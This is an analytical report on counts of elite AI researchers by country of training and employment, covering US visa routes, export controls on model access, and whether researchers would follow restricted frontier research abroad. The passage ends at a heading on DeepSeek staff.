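# Where elite AI researchers work, why they move, and whether they would follow restricted research abroad

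## Who counts as an elite AI researcher and what a restriction could lead them to do

Frontier AI research means designing and training the most capable general AI models. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, do most of it, and they recruit technical staff from all over the world. Opponents of restricting this research in a single country often argue that the country's best researchers would continue it elsewhere, so the country would lose talent without stopping the research. A restriction here means a legal limit on doing some kind of frontier research in a country, as distinct from an immigration rule, which limits who may enter.

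One version of the argument, common in Washington, is that any American self-restraint would cede ground to Beijing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe and reject this belief in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They point out that China already requires a security assessment and a filing before a company may offer a model to the public, and that companies had completed the filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that China regulates AI products, but little evidence of where researchers would go if a government stopped them from training large models at all.

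ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, concedes in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that moving development abroad is an obvious option for American companies, and names the United Arab Emirates and China as possible sites. But Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a departing company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and that the president could block the chips with export controls and the money with emergency economic powers. These measures would probably not stop individual researchers from leaving with their own savings, so evidence about whether companies can leave does not settle whether researchers can.

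Many elite AI researchers have already moved to another country at least once. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a company memo reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

### Three definitions of the elite

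Most counts of AI talent sample researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large and selective machine learning conference. The think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, began the best-known series. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives acceptance rates of about 22% for 2019 and 26% for 2022. MacroPolo also placed researchers whose papers were selected for oral presentation in a "most elite" tier, roughly the top 2% in 2022. In 2019 only 0.5% of submissions became oral presentations, so the top tier also varies in size between editions.

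The wider group has also grown. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which continues the MacroPolo series, reports that NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, and that the 2025 papers had 25,677 authors. Of its 2025 sample, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. A doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much in these figures as the head of a research group. Most of these people have never trained a frontier model, and a restriction on training one might not affect their work.

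A second definition uses citation counts, which measure how much other researchers use someone's work. They identify established figures well but newcomers badly, because citations take years to build up. MacroPolo adds that survey papers attract many citations for little new research, and that some groups of authors cite one another to raise their scores. China also tends to have a much larger share of AI research in citation studies, especially those with a low threshold. Citations are also hard to credit to individuals, because the highest-impact works of the most cited scientists tend to have many authors, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. A researcher who emigrates alone may therefore leave behind much of what made those papers possible.

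The third definition is based on employer. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 AI companies. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the list includes research scientists, research engineers, machine learning engineers and "members of technical staff". It excludes managers and executives, which may leave out some of the senior scientists who direct the research. It also excludes academics, and its only test of quality is that a leading company hired the person. Because Zeki works from public information, it may undercount the staff.

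Only the employer definition reliably covers lab researchers who have stopped publishing, and they matter most here. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind has imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI and toughened its internal review. Newer companies often publish nothing. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes a report on an analysis, co-authored by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis, of AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half of these companies had never played a leading role in a scientific paper, and together they produced about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025. Many unicorns are not frontier labs, so the figure is only a rough guide to those labs. Still, a researcher who joins a secretive lab can drop out of the conference and citation data just as a restriction on frontier work would begin to apply to them.

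### Origin, stocks, flows and rates

Public data rarely record a researcher's nationality, so most studies use the country of the first degree instead. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) calls this "a rough proxy for country of origin". An Indian citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American under this rule, although immigration law treats that person as Indian.

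To illustrate the other measures, suppose 100 elite researchers took their first degrees in country A and 50 in country B. In 2020, 60 of those from A work in A and 40 in B, while 45 of those from B work in B and 5 in A. Over the next five years, 8 of the 40 return to A, and 12 of the 60 move to B.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in B, 2020 | 40 + 45 | 85 researchers |
| Net flow from A to B, 2020 to 2025 | 12 − 8 | 4 researchers |
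| Home retention of A, 2020 | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Home retention of A, 2025 | (60 + 8 − 12) ÷ 100 | 56% |
| Five-year stay rate in B of researchers from A | (40 − 8) ÷ 40 | 80% |

The stay rate ignores the 12 newcomers. It would still be 80% if nobody new had come, so a country can keep most of its foreign researchers while losing its ability to attract more. A stay rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which group and period it covers. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*, cites a rate of three-quarters for international students who earned doctorates in any field of science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, based on how many were living in the United States in 2023.

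A reported flow for one year may also include moves from earlier years. The Carnegie Endowment gives the United States a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025, but it compares where each author took a first degree with where that author works now. The figure therefore includes moves made at any point since that degree, some of them decades ago. By the same method, country B in the example had a net gain of 35 in 2020 (40 arrivals minus 5 departures), even if nobody moved that year.

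### The visa path in the United States

Foreign researchers in the United States usually arrive as students, on F-1 visas. After graduating, they can work for 12 months while still on the student visa, through Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add another 24 months. More than 290,000 people were on OPT in the 2024–25 academic year, according to Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline*.

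The usual next step is the H-1B, a temporary visa for specialised occupations. An employer must petition for it, and demand exceeds the legal limit, as it does for employment-based green cards, which give permanent residence. The Congressional Research Service's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States* therefore describes OPT as a bridge, since three years of it give a graduate several chances at a longer-term status. Universities are exempt from the H-1B limit, so a foreign researcher can often get a visa more easily for an academic post than for a job at a lab. Most of those who get a green card find a sponsor while on an H-1B or a similar visa.

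Some researchers instead take the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status* lists evidence that counts, including scholarly articles, judging the work of others, original contributions of major significance, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. A lab researcher whose employer forbids publication has to rely on the last few of these, such as a critical role and high pay. The initial approval lasts up to three years, and extensions are granted a year at a time.

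As O'Brien stresses, the government must specifically approve each step, and the terms can change. Proposals in 2026, for example, would charge fees of around $100,000 on many H-1B petitions (Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule*, 2026) and on a full three years of OPT. A researcher's position on this path affects what a restriction would do to them. H-1B holders need a sponsoring employer, so if a restriction eliminated their jobs, they would have to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, whether or not they wanted to continue the restricted work. A citizen or green card holder could stay in the country while looking for another job.

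A visa may not be enough to do frontier work. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States until a second letter two weeks later exempted them for Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that such a ban locks out most of the labs' own engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are naturalised citizens or green card holders, whom American export rules do not treat as foreign persons.

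### Four responses to a restriction

The least disruptive response is to stay and switch to permitted work. How easy that is depends on what the law forbids. A ban on training models above a certain size would leave smaller models, applications and much safety research open. Researchers do change subject when an employer asks. In the year to July 2026, DeepMind reassigned most of the researchers named on the paper for AlphaFold2, its protein structure prediction system, to work that included its Gemini models, genomics and nuclear fusion, according to the *Financial Times* report that Nolan cites. Those researchers kept the same employer, though, which might not be possible under a legal ban. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the paper have since left DeepMind.

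Others could follow the restricted research abroad, which means both moving and continuing that research. Migration data show only the move. A Chinese researcher who loses a job in California and takes a professorship in Beijing has emigrated, but has not followed the research if the new post involves no frontier work.

A researcher could also stay in the country and work remotely for a foreign employer. A ban on the research would normally cover someone doing it from a home office, but that would be harder to detect than a large data centre. Remote work could also fall under export controls, because the June 2026 order treated online access to a model as a controlled release. A count of researchers by country would not show the change of employer. MacroPolo's data could, because its analysts recorded both where each author worked and where the employer had its headquarters. For a Tencent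 researcher in the United States, they recorded "USA" for the first and "China" for the second.

The last response is to leave frontier work for another field, a university or retirement. Some people would leave for convenience. Others would refuse the work on principle wherever it took place, and they would probably have had doubts about it before any law was passed.

### What following requires

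To follow restricted work, a researcher has to want to go, find a foreign lab with enough computing power, get a visa for that country and be free to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a country's elite researchers were willing, half of those could get a place at a suitable lab, 80% of that group could get a visa, and 90% of the remainder were free to leave. About 22% would then follow the work (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). A survey in which 60% of researchers say they would move could therefore be consistent with a much smaller exodus.

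It is hard to tell from public statements whether researchers would leave a country that restricted their work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They also note that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Someone could sign this statement and still resent a restriction imposed by only one country enough to leave.

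The need for computing power limits where researchers could go. Redwood Research notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres to the American labs, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang also see a major American lead over China in access to advanced chips, but they add that Chinese companies now train frontier models and offer work that was scarce there five or ten years ago. Foreign labs already recruit from American ones. A contributor to the online discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* cites Mistral, a French company with many former Meta and Google DeepMind staff. The contributor agrees that American staff could probably join such companies, but without taking intellectual property.

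The visa requirement affects some researchers more than others. Researchers who return to a country where they hold citizenship don't need a visa, and Chinese citizens in the United States could return to a country that also has frontier labs. Researchers from countries without frontier labs would have to choose between going home and continuing to work at one. Most Americans would need another government's permission to work abroad.

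How freely researchers can leave depends heavily on which country imposes the restriction. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that China has begun to require top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad. China also stopped the co-founders of Manus, a Chinese-born AI company based in Singapore, from leaving the country, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). Rules in force since July 2026 also limit sending technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes. Democracies seldom stop researchers at the border, but contracts can delay them. DeepMind has used noncompete clauses to keep some departing staff out of the industry for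 up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), and a foreign lab might not hold a place open that long.

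## Counts of where conference authors trained and where they work

To count elite researchers by country, analysts look up where NeurIPS authors studied and where they work now. MacroPolo did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, did it for 2025, and The Economist made a separate count of the 2025 authors for its March 2026 article *China is winning the AI talent race*. A country considering a restriction can use these counts to estimate how many researchers it could affect and to see how many of them have already changed country at least once.

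### How analysts make the counts

MacroPolo's analysts drew accepted papers at random, 175 with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 with 867 authors for 2022. They searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer, and the country of each. For graduate school, they used the highest degree a person had finished or was still working towards, so someone with a master's from Tsinghua University in Beijing who was studying for a doctorate at Stanford counted as having an American graduate education. If an author listed two employers, the analysts chose the one that matched the email address on the paper.

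The career of Kaiming He, a co-author of the widely cited ResNet paper on deep neural networks, shows how these rules work. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). He now has a tenured post at MIT and a second position at Google DeepMind. MacroPolo treats Hong Kong as part of China, so both of his degrees would count as Chinese. During his years in Beijing, his workplace would have counted as China and his employer's headquarters as the United States. With an MIT email address on his latest paper, he would now count as working in the United States. None of these entries has a date, so the data would not show when he moved or why.

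MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. A sample of 186 independent observations would have about the same margin (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 186) ≈ 7.2 points), which suggests that MacroPolo's analysts treated each paper as one observation. Treating all 867 authors as independent would give a margin of about 3 points, but co-authors often work in the same building, so the wider margin is safer. The margin is even wider for subgroups such as foreign students who took jobs in the United States.

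Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who ran the 2025 count, changed how they collected the data. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used career histories that authors had entered themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, and processed them with AI coding tools and human checks. This let them cover 10,280 researchers (*China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, The News International, 2026), about 40% of all the authors.

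Random error in a sample of that size is less than one percentage point, but selection could be a bigger problem. Stan describes the 10,000 or so as people with full career histories, from first degree to current employer. If Ma and Yang left out authors with incomplete profiles, their sample would over-represent the groups that fill in their profiles most carefully, and a larger sample would not correct that.

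### The 2019 and 2022 rounds

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reports that American institutions employed nearly 60% of the authors in 2019, compared with 10.6% in China and 10.2% in Europe. China was already the largest source of researchers, with 29% of first degrees, but only 34% of those people worked in China, while about 56% worked in the United States. Of the Chinese-origin researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88% had stayed there and 10% had returned to China. Only about one in ten authors with an American first degree worked abroad.

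MacroPolo also used its data to estimate what would happen if the United States forced researchers out, assuming that everyone affected would return to their country of origin. If the government had withdrawn the visas and immigration status of every Chinese-origin researcher, the United States would have lost 29% of its top-tier group, China's group would have more than doubled, and the American lead over China would have shrunk by two-thirds. Removing only the Chinese students would have cut the number of top-tier students in the United States by 32% and more than tripled the number in China. These results depend heavily on the assumption about return, and a count of where people already work is no evidence for it. Some might have moved to London or Toronto instead, so the estimates are best read as an upper limit on what China could have gained.

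MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the Chinese-origin share of authors had risen from 29% to 47% by 2022. About 18% of authors had American first degrees. The share working in the United States had fallen from about 59% to 42%, the New York Times reported at the time (WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*). Of the researchers working in the United States, 38% were of Chinese origin and 37% of American origin, compared with 27% and 31% in 2019.

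Researchers also seemed to be moving abroad less. MacroPolo found that 42% of the 2022 authors worked outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

### The 2025 round

China overtook the United States in the 2025 count. The table sets the rounds side by side.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 | almost 4,000 |
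| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Home retention of China | 34% | 57% | 69% | 68% |
| Home retention of the United States | about 90% | – | 89% | – |

MacroPolo put the American share for 2022 at 42%, but the Carnegie Endowment gives 46% for the same year, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives 46.4%. If the 42% and 46% figures come from the same 867 authors, sampling error would not explain the gap. One figure may count researchers by location and the other by their employer's headquarters. Counting by headquarters should give a higher American share, because American companies such as Google employ researchers abroad. MacroPolo's 2019 charts used location for some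 figures and headquarters for others.

The choice between 42% and 46% for 2022 affects when the American decline seems to have happened. If the figure is 42%, the US share fell by 17 points between 2019 and 2022 and then by only 8 points by 2025. If it is 46%, the share fell by 13 points and then 12. For comparisons with 2025, 46% is probably the better figure, since the Carnegie Endowment publishes it in the same series as the 2025 figure.

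The number of accepted authors in the United States grew by roughly half or more from 2022 to 2025 while their share fell, so the falling share doesn't mean that researchers left. MacroPolo's sample had about 4.7 authors per paper in 2022, which implies at most 12,500 authors on the 2,671 accepted papers, and fewer if some people wrote more than one. At most about 5,800 of them were in the United States. In 2025, about 8,800 of 25,677 authors, or 34%, were there. China's number at least tripled over the same period, from at most about 3,400 to about 10,400.

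### Europe, South Korea, Singapore and India

Most other places changed less. Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but China has overtaken its home retention rate of 60%. ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the ranking of top institutions. MacroPolo treated Europe as a single region. If Ma and Yang did the same, a researcher who studied in Germany and works in Zurich counts as retained, and the rate for most individual European countries would be lower.

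South Korea retains 77% of its researchers, second only to the United States. Its leading technical university, KAIST, rose 12 places to third in the institutional ranking. In Singapore, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Researchers leaving a restricted country could find strong colleagues in either country. However, the ranking is based on accepted papers and does not measure whether an institution has enough computing power to train a frontier model.

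India has lost ground as a source of researchers. Its share of all authors fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment lists no Indian institution among the leading ones in either year. According to MacroPolo, nearly all Indian-origin authors worked abroad in 2019, but about a fifth worked in India by 2022. The share of Indian researchers working in the United States fell between 2022 and 2025. They may be staying at home more often or choosing other countries, but the published shares don't distinguish between the two.

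### Home-educated and foreign-educated researchers

The share of all authors who both trained and work in China can be estimated by multiplying its share of first degrees by its home retention:

0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Of all authors, 40.6% work in China, so about 97% of those working there are home-educated. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 95% to 98%. For the United States, the same calculation gives 0.13 × 0.89 ≈ 0.12, or about 12% of all authors. Since 34.2% of all authors work in the United States, only about a third of those working there are home-educated, and the rest took their first degrees abroad. The Economist found a similar share in its own sample, where roughly 35% of authors at American institutions have an American first degree and about as many have a Chinese one.

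A restriction would therefore affect very different groups in the two countries. Most elite researchers in the United States have lived in another country, and they often know its language and may have family there. Almost no elite researchers in China have a home country elsewhere to return to, although some have studied or worked abroad.

If every Chinese-educated researcher in the United States moved to China, the assumption MacroPolo used in 2020, the American share in the newer figures would fall from 34% to about 22% and China's would rise to about 53%. A real restriction would probably cause a much smaller shift, because it would not cover the research that many of these people do.

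Home retention also includes people who left and came back. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China. Someone with a Chinese first degree who followed the same path counts as retained, just like someone who never left.

According to The Economist, about three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors continued their studies in China. Of those who earned graduate degrees abroad, 28% had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. If the other two-fifths all studied abroad, returnees would make up about 11% of Chinese-origin authors (0.4 × 0.28), or roughly one in six of the 68% now working in China. The rest of that 68% would have done their graduate studies in China.

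### Why China's share rose

The share of authors working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, an increase of 13.5 percentage points. This could be because more authors had Chinese first degrees, more of those people worked in China, or more foreign-educated researchers moved there. Multiplying the share of authors with Chinese first degrees by the share of that group working in China shows that people who both studied and worked there made up about 26.2% of all authors in 2022 (0.46 × 0.57) and 39.3% in 2025 (0.57 × 0.69). The effect of each of these two factors can be estimated by changing it while holding the other at its average for the two years.

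| Source of the rise, 2022 to 2025 | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More authors of Chinese origin | (0.57 − 0.46) × 0.63 | 6.9 |
| Higher home retention | (0.69 − 0.57) × 0.515 | 6.2 |
| More foreign-educated researchers in China | (40.6 − 39.3) − (27.1 − 26.2) | 0.4 |

Each of the two main factors accounts for about half of the rise. The same calculation for 2019 to 2022 also gives a nearly even split, with about 8 points from origin and 9 from retention.

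The growth in Chinese-origin authors depends on how many people Chinese universities train in AI and how many of them submit to NeurIPS, so it isn't evidence of migration. China has added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, according to WRAL TechWire, although Ma said many of them focus on industrial applications.

Higher retention looks more like a change in where people choose to live, but it did not require many researchers abroad to return to China. Chinese-origin authors working outside China made up about 19% of all authors in 2019 (0.29 × 0.66), 20% in 2022 and 18% in 2025. The total number of authors more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the number of Chinese-origin authors abroad must have grown too. Retention rose because the number working in China grew much faster.

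Many people in that group have not yet had to choose where to work. MacroPolo's samples included graduate students, so a doctoral student in Beijing who plans to move to California next year counts as retained. Data cited by The Economist suggest that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, against about 30% in the West. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the higher retention to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules, but the counts alone cannot show how much each contributed.

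### The "net gain" and the 30-to-1 ratio

Readers can use the published shares to check the American net gain of 2,145 researchers and the net loss of 1,729 that the Carnegie Endowment reports for China. If these figures are differences between stocks, each should equal the number of authors working in the country minus the number who earned their first degrees there.

| | Work there | First degree there | Difference | Published figure |
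|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.342 × 10,280 ≈ 3,516 | 0.13 × 10,280 ≈ 1,336 | +2,180 | +2,145 |
| China | 0.406 × 10,280 ≈ 4,174 | 0.57 × 10,280 ≈ 5,860 | −1,686 | −1,729 |

Both differences are within 50 of the published figures, and rounding in the percentages can explain the remaining gaps. This confirms that neither figure counts the people who moved in a single year.

The net gain also depends on the size of the sample. The same calculation with MacroPolo's 867 authors gives an American net gain of about 250 for 2022. America's gain therefore grew more than eightfold in raw numbers, but it fell from about 28% of all authors to 21%. China's net loss also shrank, from about 19% to 17%.

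The Carnegie Endowment also reports that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every American-origin researcher who works in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio also compares stocks of researchers at a point in time, but newspapers have often described it as movement. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) wrote of one researcher making "the opposite journey" for every 30. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) compared 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States with one who "made the reverse move".

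When a Chinese researcher goes home after ten years in California, the larger number in the ratio falls by one. The smaller number does not include this move from the United States to China, because the researcher's first degree is Chinese. The ratio would therefore stay high even if thousands of people returned, as long as some Chinese-origin researchers remained in America and few Americans moved to China.

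The fall from 46 to 30 is also weak evidence of a change. About 140 of the 867 authors in the 2022 sample were Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 means that only about three American-origin researchers in the sample worked in China. One more would have lowered the ratio to about 35 to 1.

Part of the imbalance exists because China trains many more of the authors. After adjustment for the two countries' shares of first degrees (30 × 13 ÷ 57), a Chinese-origin researcher is still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin one is to work in China. This large remaining difference suggests that few American-educated researchers have so far seen China as a place to build a career.

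### The Economist's separate count

The Economist followed MacroPolo's older method more closely. It randomly sampled 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference. Of those authors, 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, so both counts put China ahead.

The counts are similar on retention (68% and 69%) but differ on origin. The Economist found that 51% of authors had Chinese first degrees, 6 points fewer than the Carnegie Endowment found. That difference accounts for almost all of the gap between their figures for where authors work (37% and 41%). Counting each paper as one observation gives a margin of error of about 4 points for 600 papers. Chance could therefore explain the difference in where people work, but it less convincingly explains the difference in where they trained.

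The sampling method may explain some of the difference. Someone with five accepted papers is about five times as likely to appear in a random sample of papers as someone with one. The Economist's papers had between six and seven authors each, but the conference as a whole had only 4.4 distinct authors per paper, so many of them must have written several papers. If the heads of large research groups are less likely than their students to have Chinese first degrees, a sample of papers would give a lower Chinese share than a list of people.

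The counts also differ on the Chinese-origin group's share of all researchers in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment says this share rose by 4 points after 2022, which would take MacroPolo's 38% to about 42%. The Economist's figure of roughly 35% would mean a small fall. It is therefore unclear whether the United States became more or less dependent on Chinese-educated researchers in those three years, though both figures are higher than the 27% of 2019.

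The Economist adds that researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. About half of China's recent rise came from a larger share of authors with Chinese first degrees, so the forecast depends partly on who trains in AI and submits to the conference, and is not a forecast of emigration from the United States.

### One conference among many

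The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and China's open-source companies may encourage staff to publish, while much of America's leading talent works in secretive labs. These differences would raise China's share of NeurIPS authors without any change in where the best researchers live.

China also leads at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the papers from the 50 institutions that contributed most to the April 2026 meeting. Hong Kong, which MacroPolo includes in China, added 7.7%. However, the same incentives could affect ICLR, and these figures count papers from leading institutions rather than people.

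Rankings of institutions depend on how credit is divided. Peking University came first in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 ranking. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed the affiliations on every paper accepted that year. Its data put Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo divided each paper equally among its authors, so a university with one of ten authors received a tenth of the credit. Crediting every listed institution in full would favour those with many collaborations.

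The conference has also grown so quickly that its 2025 authors are a different kind of group from its 2019 authors. NeurIPS received 6,614 submissions in 2019 and 21,575 in 2025, including a 38% rise from 2024 to 2025. It still accepted about a quarter. When the field is much larger and the acceptance rate is the same, an accepted author isn't necessarily as exceptional as before, and a country that trains many new researchers quickly gains a larger share of authors. KrASIA reports 5,290 accepted papers for 2025, while the Carnegie Endowment reports 5,823. The conference's smaller tracks may account for the difference.

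### The top of the field and the labs

The counts give every author equal weight, which seems to favour China. China's lead looks much larger on the broadest measure. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The ratio is 3.6 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 among NeurIPS authors.

In MacroPolo's wider 2022 sample, Chinese-origin authors outnumbered American-origin ones by more than two to one, but they had no such lead among the most selective papers, those chosen for oral presentation. In that tier, 28% of authors were of American origin and 26% of Chinese origin, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). MacroPolo also found that far more top-tier authors worked in the United States than in any other country.

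China was also catching up in the top tier. Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work at the 2018 conference, according to an earlier count by MacroPolo (2019), and made up about a tenth of the top tier in 2019. The 2022 figures are too old to show which country leads the top tier now.

Because conference data miss many staff at secretive labs, The Economist also examined 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5. It found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, well below the 35% of American-affiliated NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees. The list included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers could be higher. Even so, conference counts may overstate how many people at American frontier labs could return to China.

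By contrast, none of the core contributors to R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. A Chinese lab could therefore produce a strong model without researchers trained in the United States, so keeping researchers from leaving America would not by itself prevent similar work in China.

In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to authors from MacroPolo's 2019 sample to see what had happened to them since, which a single round cannot show.

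## Career records of researchers who stayed, left or returned

Two counts of conference authors can give the same total even if many people moved in between. If a country has 100 foreign researchers in both 2019 and 2025, they may be the same 100 people, or 40 may have left and 40 others arrived. The difference matters to a country considering a restriction, because the people already doing the research would have to decide whether to follow it abroad. Analysts can tell the two cases apart by tracking named individuals. They can also track researchers who join a secretive lab and stop publishing, whom a later conference count would miss.

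### One hundred Chinese-origin researchers after six years

Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025, while ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to institutions in other countries. They traced all 100, so missing data can't have biased the result.

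With a group of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the stay rate runs from about 79% to 92%. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because some of these people wrote papers together and may have made similar choices. If the same proportion left every year, the yearly exit rate would be:

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

The interval for the stay rate corresponds to yearly exit rates of roughly 1.4% to 3.9%. No law restricted frontier research in the United States during this period, so the yearly exit rate of 2.3% is a useful baseline. At that rate, about 23 of 1,000 similar researchers would leave in an ordinary year. If 60 left in the year after a restriction, that would be only about 37 more than expected without it.

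Sheehan told KrASIA that America's record of retaining Chinese researchers was "honestly quite surprising". From 2018 onwards, they faced long visa renewal delays and proposals to ban Chinese students. Prosecutors also charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Other studies found a sharp rise in departures across many disciplines. Yet the 87% retention rate is close to the historical norm, since around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a PhD used to stay long term.

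These pressures made it harder to live in the United States, but the research jobs were still there. Someone who put up with a visa delay could still work at Google or run a university laboratory. The study is therefore good evidence that elite researchers tolerate a lot of inconvenience to keep such jobs, but weak evidence of what they would do if the law abolished them.

A restriction on frontier training would also affect some of the 87 more than others. In 2025, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company employees worked for seven very large technology firms, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, and three of the 87 had founded start-ups. Few university groups can afford to train a frontier model, so the professors could probably continue most of their research. At most about half of the 87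 would be likely to lose their current work.

The 87% may slightly overstate how many people stayed in the United States, because someone who moved to Microsoft's Beijing lab could still count as working at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang also compared only two dates, so someone who spent three years in China and came back would look the same as someone who never left.

### The researchers who went back

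The ten people who moved to Chinese institutions were unusually prominent. Two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

The best-known returnee is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. At Carnegie Mellon he was the lead author of several widely cited papers. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he finished his PhD in 2019 after only four years. He had interned at Google and Meta, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have taken a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. Moonshot has since raised more than $1 billion, and its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many American start-ups have built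 products on Kimi and other open Chinese models.

Sheehan and Zhuang write that Yang went back in 2023 to found Moonshot, but The Straits Times says he chose to return when he finished his PhD in 2019. If 2019 is right, he left at the start of the six years, before the pandemic and most of the later visa problems. Sheehan and Zhuang don't give departure dates for the others, so we can't tell whether departures increased as relations between the two countries worsened.

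Yao Shunyu's move is closer to what a country restricting research would worry about, because it shows that a senior researcher can leave an American frontier lab and take charge of similar research in China. According to KrASIA, Yao was a top researcher at OpenAI and left for the Chinese technology company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist.

Yang and Yao could both have continued their work in the United States, so neither was following restricted research. Well-known cases are also a poor guide to how common such moves are, because journalists write about stars who return and seldom about those who stay. But these cases do show that a low exit rate can still mean a large loss. Ten departures out of 100 would matter little if the ten were average researchers, but one of these ten founded a company that now competes with the leading American labs.

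### Who works at DeepSeek

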